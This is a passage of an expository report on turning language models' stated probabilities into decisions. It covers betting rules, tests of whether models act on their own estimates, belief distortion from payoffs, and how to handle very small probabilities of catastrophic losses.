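2(q − m)(p − m) = (m − p)² − (q − p)² + (q − m)²

A negative number of contracts means betting against the event. The first two terms on the right add up to the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The third term can't be negative, so a forecaster who is more accurate than the market on average profits on average. A slightly less accurate forecaster can also profit if their disagreements with the market are large enough.

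Equal bets don't have this guarantee. Suppose a model states 57% for nine events with a true probability of 60% and a price of 58 cents, and 70% for a tenth event with a true probability of 70% and a price of 50 cents. Overall, the model is much more accurate than the market. If it stakes $1 per event, as Yang and colleagues did in Prophet Arena, then on average it loses about 43 cents in total on the nine and gains 40 cents on the tenth. If its bets are proportional to the gap between its probability and the price, the nine bad bets are much smaller than the tenth, and the model makes a profit on average.

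The best-known alternative is the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the average logarithm of wealth if the stated probability is correct. It stakes a share of the bettor's money equal to

(q − m) / (1 − m)

At a price of 60 cents, a stated probability of 95% leads to a stake of 87.5% of the bankroll. If the true probability is 60%, the bettor has a 40% chance of losing that much on a bet with no advantage.

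Gu and colleagues report the return from their own rule and how far the other rules fell short of it, which together imply these returns for five of the better forecasters:

| Forecaster | Proportional to the gap | Fixed budget, Kelly-style weights | Smaller bets for larger gaps | Full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +38.9% | +14.6% | −0.3% | −100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +29.0% | +12.2% | −4.6% | −100% |
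| GPT-5.6 Sol | +26.7% | +11.0% | −1.8% | about +1,250% |
| GPT-5.5, one prompt | +16.8% | +8.2% | −1.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.5, another prompt | +7.3% | +5.3% | +0.3% | −100% |

Every column uses the same probabilities, so the differences between columns come entirely from the betting rule. Full Kelly betting lost everything for four of the five models. Its huge gain for GPT-5.6 Sol has a confidence interval too wide for the figure to be informative. The two versions of GPT-5.5 were less accurate than the market, and their positive returns came from the third term in the formula.

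These returns are probably overstated, because the simulation assumes that placing a bet never moves the price. They also come from selected forecasters, and most of the models in the study lost money. In a small live test, Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days, starting with $200 and finishing with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%, so a few bets produced much of the profit.

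A common protection against wrong probabilities is to bet less than the Kelly formula recommends. The trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probability is only an estimate. In the example with the 95% forecast, that reduces the stake from 87.5% to about 22%.

Code can also prevent simple accounting mistakes. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models chose their own stakes in an invented currency, and in three runs they spent about 0.2% more than they had. The overspending didn't affect their forecasts, and a single line of code could have prevented it.

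### When the rule beats the model's own choice

For yes-or-no decisions, the rule beats accepting every answer exactly when the answers it rejects are right less often than the threshold requires, and it beats rejecting every answer exactly when the answers it accepts are right more often than that.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the penalty for a wrong one is 10, so the threshold is 91%, and a model answers 100 questions. The rule accepts 40 answers, of which 80% are right, and rejects 60, of which 30% are right. It scores −48, which is better than the −450 from accepting everything but worse than the 0 from accepting nothing. Wang and colleagues found this pattern on HLE. If 95% of the accepted answers had been right, the rule would have scored 18, the best of the three.

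The rule therefore helps most when one kind of error does much more harm than another and the model ignores the difference, even if its stated probabilities are poor. It helps little when the model's usual choice is nearly always right, as on GSM8K, and in such cases it can do harm if the model is underconfident. It also adds little if the model already acts on its probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models deciding which contracts to accept made approximately rational choices, given the chances of success they had stated. Code using the same probabilities would mostly have made the same choices, including the wrong ones that resulted from inaccurate probabilities.

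Before relying on a scaffold, a pump owner with past records can run this comparison by calculating what each of four options would have cost: applying the rule, following the model's direct choices, protecting every pump, and protecting none. The last two don't require a model, and the equivalent of one of them performed best on the hardest questions in the penalty experiment.

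## Experiments that compare stated probabilities with the model's own choices

In the penalty experiment, code that used the models' stated confidence did better on the hardest questions than the models did when they chose for themselves. The models may have done worse because they never used those numbers to choose. A model may write "15%" when asked for the pump's risk and "buy" when asked whether to buy the precaution, but the two answers need not come from the same estimate. The 15% could summarize whatever the model's choices depend on, or the model could produce it only because someone asked for a number.

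A mismatch between the model's stated probability and its choices can matter even though the scaffold doesn't ask the model to choose. If the choices reflect information about the pump that the stated probability leaves out, the scaffold loses that information by using only the probability. If the stated probability changes when the prompt mentions the cost of a failure, the scaffold may count that cost twice.

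A model's choices can be consistent with its stated probability whether or not that probability is accurate. Suppose a pump's true risk is 6%, and a precaution is worth buying at 15% but not at 6%. If the model states 15% and buys the precaution, its choice is consistent with a wrong number. If it states 6% and still buys the precaution, the number is right but the choice doesn't follow from it.

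### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number per case could account for all of a model's answers about that case. They used 500 cases from each of three domains (kidney patients, Werewolf players and social-science experiments) and gave nine models 16 prompts about each case. One prompt asked for a probability, two asked for a choice among five ranges or phrases, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease.

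Twelve of the decision prompts formed four sets of three, and the prompts in each set described the same payoffs differently. In one set, the first prompt was an instruction to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%. In the second, missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third was a bet that won 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. All three had a decision threshold of 10%, the same as the pump owner's. The other sets had thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

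The researchers then assumed that each case had a hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. In their statistical model, the stated probability scatters around z, and the chance of acting rises with it:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z)

The code fits α and a positive β for each decision prompt. The threshold implied by the model's choices is the value of z whose log-odds equal −α/β, where the model acts half the time. A larger β makes the switch around this threshold sharper. If the threshold is 10% and β is 3, the model acts 80% of the time when z is 15% and 16% of the time when z is 6%.

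To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden quantity z for new cases from some of the answers and used it to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden quantity didn't improve the predictions. For these models, the predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula without data from the domain or the type of payoff description they were predicting.

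A single stated probability was nearly as useful as all the other answers together. In the best models, it retained over 90% of their predictive power, measured as

(share of pairs ordered correctly using the stated probability − 0.5) / (share using all the other answers − 0.5)

We subtract 0.5 from both accuracies because guessing would order half the pairs correctly. If all the other answers order 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone orders 87%, the result is 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. In weak models, the stated probability captured less of the hidden belief, and the hidden belief predicted the models' choices less well.

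The best models also came closest to the thresholds in the prompts. In Smolin and Wilder's plots, GPT-5.6 Terra's implied thresholds were close to the instructed ones under all three descriptions. The implied thresholds of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and changed with the description. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action, which could be reasonable for someone who dislikes risk.

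These results are strong evidence that the best models' stated probabilities and choices have a common basis, but easy cases can inflate the measured agreement. If half of a group of pumps are new and half are visibly cracked, even two unrelated methods of judging the pumps would mostly agree. The pump owner's difficult decisions are about pumps with risks near 10%, and disagreements there would barely affect a measure averaged over all pairs.

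### Bets against the stated probability

Older models did much worse in an experiment with bets. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues asked seven models for the probabilities of events in 366 Metaculus questions. In separate prompts, they gave each model $100 and the current market probability, and told it to bet to maximize its expected utility. A model that states 30% when the market probability is 45% should bet on "no".

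No model bet on the side its probability favored more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet on the opposite side in most cases. When utility was the logarithm of wealth, betting nothing would have been closer to the best bet under the model's own probabilities than the bet it made, for most models. In a simpler version with a fair coin and market odds of 25% or 75%, all models except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side every time.

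However, the market probability appeared only in the betting prompt, and it is evidence about the event. A model that stated 30% might sensibly move to 44% after seeing a market at 45%, and small random differences between answers would then decide which side it bet on. This could reduce the agreement to about half but not much below it, so it doesn't fully explain the GPT models' results. The prompt may also have contributed, because the only worked example in the version that Pal and colleagues print in full is a bet on "yes". They also didn't record the estimate each model used when betting, so they can't tell whether a model changed its probability or failed to act on an unchanged one.

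In a second experiment, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool when unsure. They searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but Mistral Small's stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether it searched. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini most consistently defended answers they were confident in and gave up those they doubted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than some small open models. This experiment measured confidence with token probabilities and answer frequencies, so it is only indirect evidence about stated probabilities.

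Pal and colleagues conclude that a model's calibration is a poor guide to its consistency, meaning whether it acts on its confidence. Across their experiments, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. Each correlation uses at most seven models, so these averages are very uncertain. Still, the finding supports testing consistency separately from calibration.

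### Could a rational agent hold this belief?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes a test that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. The researchers ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition. In a separate conversation, they describe the same patient and ask the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then check whether, among patients with the same stated probability, the model's choice helps predict who actually has the condition.

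Suppose a model states a 10% chance of failure for each of 100 pumps and, when asked separately, chooses to protect 50 of them. If five pumps in each half fail, the choices add no information to the stated probability. If nine of the protected pumps fail and only one of the others does, the model could distinguish riskier pumps from safer ones, even though it gave them all the same probability. Someone who believed that every pump had a 10% risk might protect some at random, but couldn't pick out the ones that would fail. This conclusion holds whatever the costs are, and the proof also covers agents that make random mistakes or dislike risk.

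In the second test, a higher stated probability should shift the model's choices toward actions that are worth more when the condition is present. A model that passes both tests behaves indistinguishably from some approximately rational agent that believes the stated numbers. This doesn't prove the model believes them, because a sufficiently skilled deceiver would also pass.

The researchers ran the tests on four models and four medical tasks, with 200 patients per task and five repetitions. In all 16 combinations, the choices contained information about the outcome that the stated probabilities left out. To measure how much, they trained a program to predict the outcome from the stated probability, then added the model's choice and recorded how far the squared error fell:

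| Model | Average reduction in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

The paper calls the discrepancies small for the strongest models. But if the Brier score were 0.16, a 5% reduction would be 0.008, about the same as the expected gain from stating 6% instead of 15% for the pump. The results on the second condition were better, with choices clearly moving in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly violating the condition in only one (Llama on childhood fever).

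Recalibration couldn't solve the problem, because a recalibration function converts every 10% to the same new number and so can't separate pumps that all had a stated probability of 10%. When the researchers tried isotonic regression, their estimate of the missing information rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. One likely reason is that isotonic regression often merges several stated probabilities into one, which leaves more information for the choices to add.

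Random variation may explain much of the failure. Repeated answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on average. For example, suppose half of the pumps have a 5% risk of failing and half have a 25% risk, and the model classifies pumps correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors in each conversation. In one conversation it states the risk for the type it identifies, and in another it protects the pumps it classifies as high-risk. Among the pumps for which it states 25%, those it protects fail 23.8% of the time and the others fail 15% of the time. The choice adds information only because it reflects a second, independent judgment of the same pump.

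If noise is the main cause, the scaffold can recover much of the missing information by averaging several stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. When they compared the choices with a belief estimated from all 16 answers, the best models' choices added little information beyond that estimate. But the estimate included the choices themselves, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

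### Belief distortion

The size of the payoffs is not evidence about the pump's condition, so adding them to the prompt shouldn't change the risk a model states. If the stated risk does change, this is called belief distortion. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* measures it in six small open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loans, hospital patients and machine failures. They first asked for each probability five times, without mentioning a decision, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they added the payoffs and asked for a probability and a choice.

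The researchers combined every case with five pairs of costs and eight descriptions, including insurance, a bet, a flat fee and a bare ratio of costs. With two repetitions, this made 16,000 decision prompts per prompting style.

Since answers vary anyway, some of the change is noise. If σ₁ is the standard deviation of a single answer with payoffs and σ₂ that of a single answer without them, the average change from noise alone is about

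√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5)

If both are 10 points, this comes to 8.7 points. The researchers subtract the square of this figure from the square of the observed change, then take the square root, so an average change of 20 points would leave √(20² − 8.7²) = 18 points of distortion.

When the models had to answer without reasoning, the distortion was 16 to 24 points. The lower figure is about the size of the average shift that anchors caused in Kraishan's experiment. When the prompts asked for reasoning first, the distortion ranged from 10 to 27 points, so reasoning didn't reliably remove it. The measure doesn't capture direction, so it doesn't show whether the models overstated or understated the risk of costly events.

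Some of the distortion may come from a reasonable inference that was wrong in this experiment. Real insurers set premiums according to risk, so a premium of 100 for a payout of 1,100 suggests a risk of about 9% or less. The researchers made the premiums uninformative by attaching every pair of costs to every case, but the models had no access to that information.

The models' choices often contradicted even the probabilities they stated in the same reply. Without reasoning, this happened in a quarter to half of the decisions, compared with half expected from guessing. With reasoning, the rate fell to between 5% and 8% for three of the better models, but the smaller models still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of decisions.

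### What training repaired

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples that paired the probability a model had stated without seeing payoffs with the best action given that probability. The fine-tuning didn't use the true outcomes, so it trained the models to act consistently with their stated probabilities rather than to state more accurate ones.

In the version without reasoning, belief distortion fell to between 2 and 12 points, and all six models contradicted themselves less often. The two improvements carried over to new material in different ways:

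| New in the test | Choices that contradict the stated probability | Belief distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the case | At most 3 points more often than on familiar subjects | Two to three times as large |
| Whole class of payoff descriptions | 16% to 43% of choices | At most 2 points larger |

A scaffold needs only the stable probability from the model, because the scaffold's code makes the choice. This avoids the worst failure in the table, but the weaker transfer between subjects is still a problem. A developer who trains a model on loan applications should therefore measure its distortion again before using the model for pumps.

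Training the models to reason through the payoffs gave the most consistent choices on familiar kinds of descriptions, with contradictions in fewer than 2% of cases for three models. But on new kinds of descriptions, three models did worse than they had before training, when they were only prompted to reason. They had learned to handle particular kinds of payoffs better than they had learned the general rule.

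Untrained models also rarely detected when a prompt left out one of the costs. Without reasoning, they correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases. A scaffold can avoid this problem with a line of code that stops the calculation if a cost is missing.

### Asking before the payoffs appear

The simplest protection against belief distortion is to ask for the probability before showing the model any payoffs. In a long conversation, the model may have seen them many messages earlier, so the scaffold needs to ask in a new conversation.

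The case for this rule is based more on logic than on measured accuracy. If two owners have identical pumps but different costs, the risk of failure is the same for both, so a probability that depends on the costs must be wrong for at least one of them. But *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* compares each model only with its own earlier answer, so it doesn't show that probabilities stated without payoffs are closer to the real frequencies.

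Evidence and payoffs can also be hard to separate. A maintenance log might include a note that a pump supplies a hospital. The note shows that a failure would be serious, but it may also mean that engineers inspect the pump more often, which lowers its risk. Removing the note would discard that evidence. Similarly, the penalty a supplier pays for late delivery affects how likely it is to deliver on time, so a forecast should take the penalty into account. The scaffold should leave out what the outcome is worth to the person deciding, but keep the incentives of the people who can influence it.

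A developer can check whether costs still affect the model's estimate by asking for the same probability with several different costs. They do if the answers differ by more than repeated answers to a single prompt.

### How far capability explains the disagreement

Bryan Wilder co-wrote the most favorable of the four papers and also the two that found gaps, one in medical diagnosis and one in small models, so the papers don't represent opposing camps. No two of the papers tested the same model.

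More capable models seem to act more consistently on their stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder found this trend across nine models, and the weakest ones had the same kinds of problems as the small models in the distortion experiment. In the medical tests, Llama 4 Scout had the largest gap, but the other three models differed too little to rank.

Reasoning accounts for part of the trend. In the distortion experiment, larger models contradicted themselves almost as often as smaller ones when they had to answer immediately, but much less often when they could work through the payoffs first. Smolin and Wilder's prompts asked for reasoning before every answer, so a developer who turns reasoning off to save money may lose much of the consistency that the best models showed.

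Differences in model capability can't fully explain the different results. The models in the penalty experiment, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept answering even when the penalties made answering worthwhile only at 91% confidence or higher. Smolin and Wilder tested thresholds no higher than 33.3%, and their prompts asked for decisions about patients, players and experiments rather than about whether the model itself should answer, so a model could follow a 10% threshold for screening patients and still answer questions when it should abstain.

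An owner with past failure records can test directly whether the stated probabilities leave out information that affects the model's choices. The owner groups pumps with similar stated risks, asks the model in a separate conversation which ones it would protect, and compares the failure rates of the chosen and unchosen pumps within each group. If the chosen pumps failed more often, the cause may be noise, in which case averaging more answers should narrow the gap. If a gap remains, the owner can fit a correction that uses both the stated probability and the choice.

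## Very small probabilities and very large losses

In the original pump decision, an unprotected failure cost ten times as much as the precaution, so the threshold was 10%. Suppose instead the pump cools a chemical plant, where an explosion would cost a billion and a safety system that rules it out costs 1,000. The threshold is then 1,000/1,000,000,000, or one in a million.

If the true risk is 1 in 10,000 and the model states 0%, the scaffold saves 1,000 and accepts an expected loss of 100,000, so the regret is 99,000. If the true risk is 1 in 10 million and the model states 1 in 10,000, the scaffold pays 1,000 to avoid an expected loss of 100, so the regret is 900.

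When the possible loss is this much larger than the cost of protection, buying whenever in doubt is sensible for a single decision but works badly for a long list. Suppose a model lists 10,000 ways the plant could explode, each needing its own safety system. The true risk is 1 in 10,000 for ten of them and 1 in 10 million for the other 9,990, but the model's stated probability is 1 in 10,000 for all of them. The scaffold therefore recommends buying every system, for a total of 10 million. Protecting against the ten serious hazards would cost 10,000 and prevent an expected loss of 1 million. Spending the other 9.99 million would prevent an expected loss of only 999,000.

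A budget of 1 million makes this worse. It pays for 1,000 systems, and because the stated risks are all equal, the scaffold has no basis for choosing where to install them. On average it covers one of the ten serious hazards, so it spends 1 million to prevent about 200,000 in losses. If the model's errors varied, the scaffold would rank the hazards by stated risk and, because of the optimizer's curse, spend first on the most overestimated ones.

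One catastrophic state can also outweigh the rest of the sum. Suppose an explosion at the plant would cause a loss of 1 billion, and layout A earns 5,000 a year more than layout B. If the model states an annual explosion risk of 3 in 100,000 for A and 2 in 100,000 for B, A's expected loss is 10,000 a year higher, so the scaffold chooses B. Even perfect forecasts of prices, repairs and demand might not change that choice. If the prompt asks for whole percentages, both risks probably become 0% and the scaffold chooses A. If one of them becomes 1%, that layout's expected loss is 10 million. Whole percentages only allow expected losses in multiples of 10 million, so they cannot produce the 100,000 that is correct for a risk of 1 in 10,000.

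### Why the number is hard to check

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a record with no events rules out only probabilities above about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. An owner with 300 plant-years of operation and no explosions can conclude that the annual risk is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million plant-years without an explosion.

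A record of outcomes can refute a very low probability estimate more easily than it can confirm one. In his appendix to the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* accident, Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the risk of losing a space shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttles flew 135 times, and two were lost. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

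Errors of this kind barely change the Brier score. Stating 1 in 1,000 for a one-in-a-million event raises the expected score by about 0.000001. The difference in score between stating 6% and 15% for the pump was about 8,000 times larger, and even that would be too small to detect in most comparisons between models.

A developer could pool many different questions instead. If a model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to each of 30,000 unrelated events and none of them happens, those probabilities are probably not too low on average. But 30,000 questions is about 30 times as many as ForecastBench has, and the result would be only weak evidence about any single probability.

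*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests testing a risk estimate on smaller, more common accidents if it also predicts those. If the reasoning behind a stated explosion risk also implies three small leaks a year, the owner can check the maintenance log. A good match is only partial evidence, because an explosion may have causes that leaks don't.

### Scoring rules for rare events

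Researchers have designed scoring rules for probabilities this small, but the rules apply to estimates of a model's output frequencies, not to probabilities the model states. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a model will produce a particular token when it receives random inputs of a given type. An experimenter with enough computing power can measure this frequency.

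"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran three small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs each to find how often they produced each token, and selected tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. With so few runs, simple counting would nearly always return zero, whether the true frequency was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The most successful methods searched for inputs that make the token more likely, then reweighted the results to correct for the search.

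To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so an estimate that is 100 times too low scores the same at any level of rarity. It is infinite if the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this with a loss that weights each decision threshold t by

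(t + ε)^(−α)

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. With ε at zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. For a true probability of one in a million, the losses are:

| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito loss | Loss with α = 1.5, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
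| 1 in 10,000 (100 times too high) | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| 1 in 100 million (100 times too low) | 9.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 94.4 | 16.2 |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | infinite | infinite |

Squared error penalizes the overestimate 10,000 times as much as the underestimate, and it penalizes the underestimate almost the same as an estimate of zero. With α = 2 and ε = 1 in 100 million, an estimate of zero has a finite loss of about 95.

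The best estimation method depended on α. Parulekar and Liu's new method often did best when the penalties were roughly symmetric, while an older method that tends to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized more. The plant owner, who can lose 99,000 by underestimating the probability and 900 by overestimating it, would probably prefer to overestimate.

These losses need the true probability, which is unknown for an explosion. The Itakura–Saito loss can also score single outcomes, as ln q if nothing happens and ln q + 1/q if the event occurs, and a forecaster still does best on average by stating the true probability. But this doesn't make up for the missing data, because a lower number always scores better as long as nothing happens. Someone who states one in a billion for a one-in-a-million risk will score better than an accurate forecaster every year until an explosion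 adds a billion to their loss.

### How small do models' numbers get?

No published experiment appears to have scored language models' stated probabilities against known frequencies below 1%, or to have compared percentages with "1 in X" answers in that range. It is therefore unknown how often current models round a small risk to zero, or how low their stated probabilities normally go.

The usual prompts allow small values but don't encourage them. Those in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) ask for an estimate between 0% and 100% in the form "Forecast: X%", so a model could reply "0.0001%". One of them also tells the model not to favor round numbers unnecessarily.

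Models can give probabilities below 1% in single answers, though they may not keep them that low. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.5% as one of its estimates for the birdwatching truck driver, but the AIA Forecaster calculated a 0.6% risk to César Cielo's record and then raised it to 3% to allow for unknowns. The same fivefold increase would raise the plant's risk from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 800,000, which would lead the scaffold to buy the safety system.

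How the code adjusts a model's probability can matter more than the probability itself. Aitchison and colleagues set a minimum of 5% for pooled probabilities, which would put the expected loss from an explosion at 50 million or more for every plant. The AIA Forecaster's slope of √3 causes the opposite error, turning 1 in 10,000 into about 1 in 8.5 million. This reduces the expected loss from 100,000 to about 118, so the scaffold no longer buys the system.

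Probability estimates for rare events could be tested directly. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, proposes testing people on rare events with known rates, such as death by lightning or a falling refrigerator. A language model has probably read the lightning statistics, so a good answer might only show recall. Failure rates from unpublished company records would make a better test.

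The questions would also have to specify the period each probability covers. Karger puts the risk of dying from a bee or wasp sting at around 1 in 50,000. If this is a lifetime risk, the annual risk is about 1 in 4 million, assuming an 80-year life. A scaffold that mixed up the two periods would get the plant decision wrong even if the probability it was given was correct.

### Percentages, odds and reference points

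Experiments on people suggest that the form of the question could matter a lot. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed several hundred members of the public alongside its tournament on threats to humanity. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten known low-probability events with their probabilities and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million.

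These are reductions by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. If the catastrophe cost $1 billion, a 2% risk would justify spending up to $20 million to prevent it, and a risk of 1 in 30 million would justify spending up to about $33.

The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop, because the researchers seem to have changed two things at once. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that the new question used odds instead of percentages and also added examples. One reader thinks the odds matter most, because "0.1%" sounds low and "1 in a thousand" sounds high, although they are equal. Another expects the examples to matter more, and proposes comparing percentages shown with very rare events to odds shown with common ones.

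Research on how people read risks supports the first reader's idea. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to convey "very unlikely" would then have to choose a smaller probability when answering in the "1 in X" format. For probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals, the paper suggests that frequencies may be more useful, but it advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X.

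The examples themselves influenced some answers. When the institute removed the lowest ones in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says these people could be badly miscalibrated or could just mean that the risk is very low, but a scaffold would multiply their number by a billion in either case.

Reference points can also help. Rodriguez first guessed that the risk of dying from a sting was less than one in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to his figure of 1 in 50,000. This was one person and one question, and Karger says he doesn't know whether such examples improve forecasts on average.

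At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the reference points on experts or superforecasters. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. All four figures are above a threshold of one in a million, so the groups' disagreement would not have affected a choice based on that threshold. In the public survey, however, the new question moved the median across it.

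An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expects a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Another reader replies that a thousandfold drop would also be a smaller effect. Such a drop would lower the superforecasters' probability from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the spending it justifies from 3.8 million to 3,800.

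A developer could easily run the missing comparison on a language model by asking for the same risk as a percentage and as a number of cases per 10 million, each with and without examples. Models' answers may be no more stable than the public's, since anchors shifted models' answers in most of the experiments on ordinary quantities. If the four answers differ by a factor of a thousand, the developer will know not to base the decision on any one of them.

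### Pooling in the tail

Averaging several of a model's answers doesn't settle what probability to use, because the result can depend on the type of average. If a model gives a risk of one in a million in nine runs and 1% in the tenth, the median is one in a million but the mean is about one in a thousand, so the expected loss differs by a factor of about 1,000.

| Pooling rule | Pooled risk | Expected loss | Highest price worth paying for the safety system |
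|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | about 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,900 | 1,000,900 |
| Geometric mean | about 1 in 400,000 | 2,512 | 2,512 |
| Median | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For probabilities this small, the geometric mean gives almost the same result as averaging the log-odds. If the system cost 10,000, the mean would favor buying it and the other two rules would not. The choice of rule made little difference to the average score with ordinary probabilities, but here the mean is about 400 times the geometric mean, and one run accounts for nearly all of the mean.

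The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean are right under different assumptions about the ten runs. If exactly one run is correct and each is equally likely to be that one, the law of total probability gives the arithmetic mean. If each run's answer is the same true risk multiplied by a random error that is equally likely to raise or lower it, the geometric mean is a better estimate. Reading the run that gave 1% may show which assumption holds.

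The mean also varies widely between batches. Suppose a model answers 1% in one run out of a hundred and 1 in a million in the others. The long-run mean is about 1 in 10,000, but about 90% of ten-run batches will contain no 1% answer and will average 1 in a million. The rest will average about 1 in 1,000 or more. The owner would need several hundred runs to get a steady figure, and it would still depend on the rare answers.

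### When the argument behind the estimate is wrong

Taking the mean makes sense when one of several accounts of a risk may be right, and this also applies to a single estimate that may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg consider a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report can give only the probability that holds if its own argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the probability the reader needs is

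P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In the example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying these gives one in a million, which makes the total probability of catastrophe about a thousand times the report's figure. The total can never be lower than this product.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that leading ones do, so a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. They describe three kinds of flaw. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model can leave something out, as it did for the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4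 to 8. The calculation can also contain a mistake, such as the mismatch between metric and imperial units that destroyed a Mars probe in 1999.

"Probing the Improbable" uses particle colliders as its main case. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument has about 30 steps, so if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw five years after the collider started running. The argument relied on the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived.

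Language models make mistakes more often than that. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers to about 3% of Sánchez's easy questions about charts and tables. If its reasoning about the plant is flawed as often, and the risk of an explosion in that case is 1 in 1,000, the true risk is at least 3 in 100,000. This is 30 times the threshold, no matter how low the model's estimate is.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is close to zero, a flaw is more likely to mean the risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. But the floor depends on the probability of a catastrophe given a flawed argument, which they call the most difficult term to estimate, and nobody can check it any more than the original number. If this probability is 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 1,000, the floor for the plant drops to 3 in a billion and the scaffold doesn't buy.

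Applying the floor to a long list of hazards also brings back the budget problem. A floor of 3 in 100,000 under each of the 10,000 ways the plant could explode would make every safety system look worth buying. Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, the world is just as likely to end if nobody drops the pencil, so the two expected losses cancel. For a scaffold, the relevant figure is therefore how much the action changes the risk. Shutting down the plant prevents an explosion even if the risk analysis is wrong. A safety valve designed from the same analysis may fail in the cases the analysis missed, so the floor is a weaker reason to buy it.

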